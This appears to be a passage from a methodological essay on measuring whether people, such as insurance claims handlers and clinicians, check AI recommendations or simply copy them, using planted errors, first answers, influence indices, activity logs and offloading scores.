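Suppose handlers get 20% of claims wrong when working alone and follow 50% of the wrong recommendations (f). Then the share they copy without assessing the claim (d) is 37.5%. This assumes that a wrong recommendation has no effect on handlers who do assess the claim. If it sways some of them, d is lower. Apart from sampling error, d can't exceed f whatever the error rate, so a low f can rule out widespread delegation.

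Results also depend on what counts as catching an error. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts expressed disagreement with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. But they revised their own ratings about equally often for both (21% and 17%). Counting only the revisions would have missed most of the evidence that the experts had noticed a problem. An insurer should therefore record whether handlers raise a doubt as well as what they decide.

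Planting errors can change the behaviour the office wants to measure. Pistillo and colleagues warn that such tests probably overstate how many real errors people catch, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. Handlers may also notice that the system has become less reliable. If 2% of its recommendations are normally wrong and the office plants errors in another 10%, checking becomes much more worthwhile, so handlers who used to delegate may stop.

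A test with few planted errors gives an imprecise result for an individual. A handler who follows all ten wrong recommendations may have copied every one, but the result is also compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with her catching up to 26% of such errors in the long run.

### A first answer before the recommendation

Researchers can find out whether a recommendation changed someone's answer by asking for an answer before showing the recommendation. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, notes that it is important to know whether people were right before they received advice.

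*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) used first answers to count both kinds of mistake among teams that answered questions with AI help. Wrong advice misled teams in 1.7% of the cases where they had been right at first, and teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to adopt a correct answer. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, teams missed 64.5% of these opportunities.

*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) develops a larger set of measures from the same idea. It sorts every case by whether the person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer were right, which gives eight patterns. For example, "right, wrong, wrong" means the person gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. Agreement rates count this case the same as "wrong, wrong, wrong", in which the person made the mistake before seeing the advice.

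Their influence index measures how much closer people moved to the AI's answers:

influence index = adjusted agreement of final answers with the AI − adjusted agreement of first answers with the AI

The adjustment removes agreement that would occur by chance. Suppose a handler and a system each recommend paying 80% of claims. They would agree on 68% of claims even if their answers were unrelated (0.8² + 0.2²). If they actually agree on 74% before the handler sees the system's recommendation, the adjusted agreement is about (74 − 68) / (100 − 68), or 0.19. If they agree on 84% afterwards, it is 0.50, so the influence index is 0.31 (0.50 − 0.19).

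The researchers applied their measures to four medical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw advice and could then change their answer. They report a total of 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions, although the four samples they describe add up to 314 people.

| | Endoscopy | Spine X-ray | ECG | Knee MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 274 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| Final answers that agreed with the AI | 81% | 72% | 79% | 71% |
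| Cases in which they switched to the AI's answer | 7% | 19% | 10% | 3% |
| Influence index | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

The X-ray and MRI studies had almost the same agreement rate, but the orthopaedists in the X-ray study switched to the AI's answer about six times as often as the radiologists in the MRI study. In the MRI study, 68 of the 71 percentage points of agreement already existed before the radiologists saw the advice. Their main problem was ignoring good advice. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they usually kept the wrong answer. (The index of zero is hard to reconcile with the results for subgroups of these radiologists, which range from 0.03 to 0.18, but all of these are low.)

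The measures can also reveal influence that makes decisions worse. Orthopaedists with low confidence had an influence index of 0.46, compared with 0.16 for their more confident colleagues, and changed slightly more answers for the worse than for the better. Their agreement rates, 80% and 73%, barely show this. With seven orthopaedists and 12 images, this is only an illustration, and Campagner and colleagues didn't correct for the many comparisons they made.

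Another of their measures, appropriate influence, is harder to interpret. It compares how often clinicians used the advice well with how often they would have done so by chance, and it was negative in three of the four studies. If a clinician was already right and the AI agreed, the case counts as good use only if she became more confident. The chance rate assumes that confidence rises half the time and falls half the time, but it can also stay the same. A clinician who is sure of a right answer and stays sure therefore lowers the score, so the negative values don't show that most clinicians used the advice badly.

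None of these measures shows what the clinicians would have done if the advice had been on the screen from the start. A high influence index also does not prove that somebody delegated. A handler who guesses at random and then copies every recommendation would have an index close to 1, but a novice who compares each recommendation with the file and learns from it could also have a high index. An insurer could ask its handlers to answer a random sample of claims before seeing the recommendation. This would show how often they agree with the system anyway, and the rest of their work would stay the same.

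### What the person looked at

Process tracing means recording what people do while making a decision. For example, an insurer could put each document behind its own tab and log which tabs a claims handler opens. If she never opens the decisive police report, she hasn't assessed it, even if she spends five minutes on the claim. If she opens no documents, hasn't seen the claim before and still enters the recommended answer, she almost certainly didn't assess the claim herself.

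In his test on AI reviewers, Lijo used a log of this kind, a count of lookups, so he did not have to rely on the reviewers' own accounts of how carefully they had checked.

Handlers may open a document without reading it. Tabs also make information harder to look through, so handlers may look at less than they would on a single page. If they know that the office logs the tabs, they may click through all of them. A supervisor also cannot treat an unopened file and a fast decision as independent evidence, because a handler who opens nothing will nearly always be fast.

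Eye tracking measures reading more directly than decision time does. A camera estimates where on the screen a person is looking, which can show that her gaze never reached the decisive line. If she did look at the line, eye tracking can't establish whether she understood it or gave it any weight. Recording mouse movements is cheaper, but the pointer may rest in one part of the screen while she reads another.

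Logs are more informative when researchers combine them with planted errors. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 77 people a chatbot that had been instructed to include plausible mistakes. Participants used it to rank survival equipment, summarise a 700-word article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. A browser extension logged their clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses of more than three seconds. Software then grouped similar stretches of activity, and the researchers checked which groups of activity came from people whose work had suffered most from the planted mistakes.

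In the article and trip tasks, some people first scrolled through the task without using the chatbot. This never happened in the groups with high overreliance. People who let more mistakes into their travel plans typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, while those who let in fewer did so one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text afterwards.

A long pause did not always go with independent judgement. In the ranking task, one group of nine people paused for a long time before typing to the chatbot but had high overreliance. Liu and colleagues think these people hesitated and then trusted the chatbot anyway.

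These patterns can't yet identify a delegated decision. The study gave every stretch of activity the person's score for the whole task, so it doesn't show that what someone did in a particular minute led to a mistake. The software found 154 groups, but of those that passed the researchers' checks, only 18 had notably high or low overreliance.

### Counting the steps a tool saved

Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, measure reliance by how much work a person would have had to do without the AI. They record someone's keystrokes, clicks and screen, and a language model turns the recording into a list of steps, such as "test the timer" or "edit the layout". Another model finds the steps that involved AI and replaces each one with the steps an average person would have needed without it. The result is a counterfactual workflow, meaning an estimate of how the work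 would have gone otherwise. If the real workflow has n steps and the counterfactual one has m, then

offloading score = (m − n) / m

Suppose a programmer takes 100 steps, ten of them with AI, and each of those ten would have taken six steps by hand. Without AI, the work would have taken 90 + 60 = 150 steps, so the score is 50/150, or 0.33. In one of the paper's examples, a programmer accepted some AI-written layout changes, and the model replaced this with nine steps, including finding the right files, editing them, running tests and saving the changes with a description. Some programmers would have skipped the tests, which would make the score too high for them. Twenty participants rated a sample of these replacements for their own work and considered about 85% at least plausible.

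The researchers tested the score on 40 freelance programmers who built small web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. Because earlier research had linked time pressure to greater reliance, the researchers expected a good measure to be higher in the one-hour group. The average score was 0.451 with one hour and 0.308 with four (p = 0.018).

The score had a correlation of 0.37 with the time limit, compared with 0.17 for the next best measures, which were the share of code that came from AI and the share of time spent using it. The number of interactions with the AI and the programmers' own ratings of mental effort had correlations close to zero.

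The advantage over simpler measures may be smaller than this. The paper reports a correlation of 0.17 for the share of code, with a p-value of 0.072, but with 40 people that correlation would have a p-value of about 0.3. If the p-value is right, the correlation was nearer 0.29. The share of steps that involved AI also distinguished the groups (16.4% against 9.7%, p = 0.03), and measuring it doesn't require a counterfactual workflow. The test also assumes that a deadline makes people rely more on AI, but the experiments on deadlines described earlier gave mixed results.

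A bigger problem for a supervisor is that the score doesn't distinguish delegation from efficiency. Suppose a claim would take twelve steps without a system and takes three with it. The score is 0.75 whether the system found the decisive document for the handler or she read none of the documents. Careful checking lowers the score only a little. If the programmer with 100 steps spent 20 more reading the AI's code, her score would fall from 0.33 to 0.29.

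Padmakumar and colleagues also labelled what people did with the AI's output, which gives more information about checking. Programmers with one hour reused it directly in 25.6% of the labelled interactions, compared with 11.9% for those with four hours, and they rejected it less often (15.6% compared with 22.8%). However, people may read the output carefully before reusing it directly, and the log would not show this.

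### Asking for an explanation afterwards

Someone who has assessed a case should be able to answer questions about it. After the programming task, Padmakumar and colleagues asked each participant ten questions about how their application worked, such as how it stored data. A language model then compared the answers with the code. In interviews, some people with high offloading scores and poor answers said they hadn't known their application had certain features.

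Across all participants, higher offloading scores were only weakly correlated with worse answers (−0.145, which could easily be chance with 40 people). The correlation strengthened to −0.44 when the researchers excluded 11 people who had relied heavily on AI and still answered well. But the researchers chose this group because it didn't fit the trend, so excluding it was bound to strengthen the correlation. Five of the 11 said they had used AI for features they didn't know how to build. They may have learned from the AI while it did much of the work.

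A claims office could stop a handler after a few randomly chosen decisions and ask what the claimant said had caused the damage. The questions should be about facts that appear in the file but not in the system's output, so that she can't answer by repeating the system's reasons. They should also come immediately, since a handler who decides 60 claims a day may assess one properly in the morning and forget it by noon. If she expects questions, she may read more carefully or memorise details irrelevant to the decision. A wrong answer is weak evidence about a single claim, but a handler who can almost never answer probably isn't reading the files.

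### A study that separates delegation from efficient use

One experiment could combine several of these measures. Researchers would randomly assign claims handlers to get no output, only "pay" or "refuse", or that verdict with a short reason. The claim and the output would be on separate tabs, with only one visible at a time, so the software could record the time spent on each. In the earlier proposal to teach handlers short codes, researchers would instead infer the time spent guessing from differences in total time.

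Everyone would decide the same 40 claims, with no time limit. For eight of the claims, the recommendation would be wrong in a way that the file reveals. The group without output would show how often handlers get those eight claims wrong anyway. The main explanations for a change in decision time then predict different results:

| Explanation | Time on the claim, compared with no output | Time on the output | Wrong recommendations followed |
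|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Close to zero on delegated claims | Short, unless they puzzle over the verdict first | All those on delegated claims |
| Efficient use | Shorter, but long enough to find the relevant facts | Short | No more than the mistakes made without output |
| Puzzling over the output | About the same | Long without reasons, short with them | No more than the mistakes made without output |
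| Deference after assessment | About the same or longer | Short or long | More than the mistakes made without output |

More than one explanation may be true at once. Suppose handlers who see no system output spend 40 seconds on a claim. Those who see only a verdict spend 22 seconds on the claim and 18 on the output, while those who also see a reason spend 22 seconds on the claim and 5 on the output. The totals are 40, 40 and 27 seconds, but timing the claim and the output separately shows that both kinds of output cut the time spent on the claim by 18 seconds.

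Those 18 seconds could reflect efficient use or delegation, and how often handlers follow the wrong recommendations helps to show which. If handlers without output get 15% of the eight claims wrong and those with output follow 17% of the wrong recommendations, the saving looks like efficient use. If they follow 45%, they may be copying about 35% of the recommendations, by the formula for planted errors. The time spent on each claim can then distinguish copying from deference after assessment, because a handler who copied a wrong recommendation will have spent almost no time on that claim, while one who assessed it and then deferred will have spent a normal amount.

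The time recorded on a claim could still include time spent working out the system's reasons, because a handler who sees only "refuse" may search the file for an explanation. The software should therefore record time on the claim separately before and after the handler first opens the system's output. If handlers who are given no reasons search the file more after opening the output than handlers who are given them, that would suggest they were looking for the system's reasons, although they might also be checking the verdict.

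One in five recommendations in the study would be wrong, so handlers would have more reason to check them than in an office with a better system, where one in fifty is wrong. The study would therefore probably understate delegation in such an office. Using fewer wrong recommendations would be more realistic but would require more claims.

Eight wrong recommendations per person are enough to notice someone who copies everything, since she would follow all eight, but too few to judge everyone individually. A handler who copies a third of all recommendations, and makes the usual 15% of mistakes on the rest, would follow two or fewer of the eight about 25% of the time, compared with about 90% for a handler who never copies.
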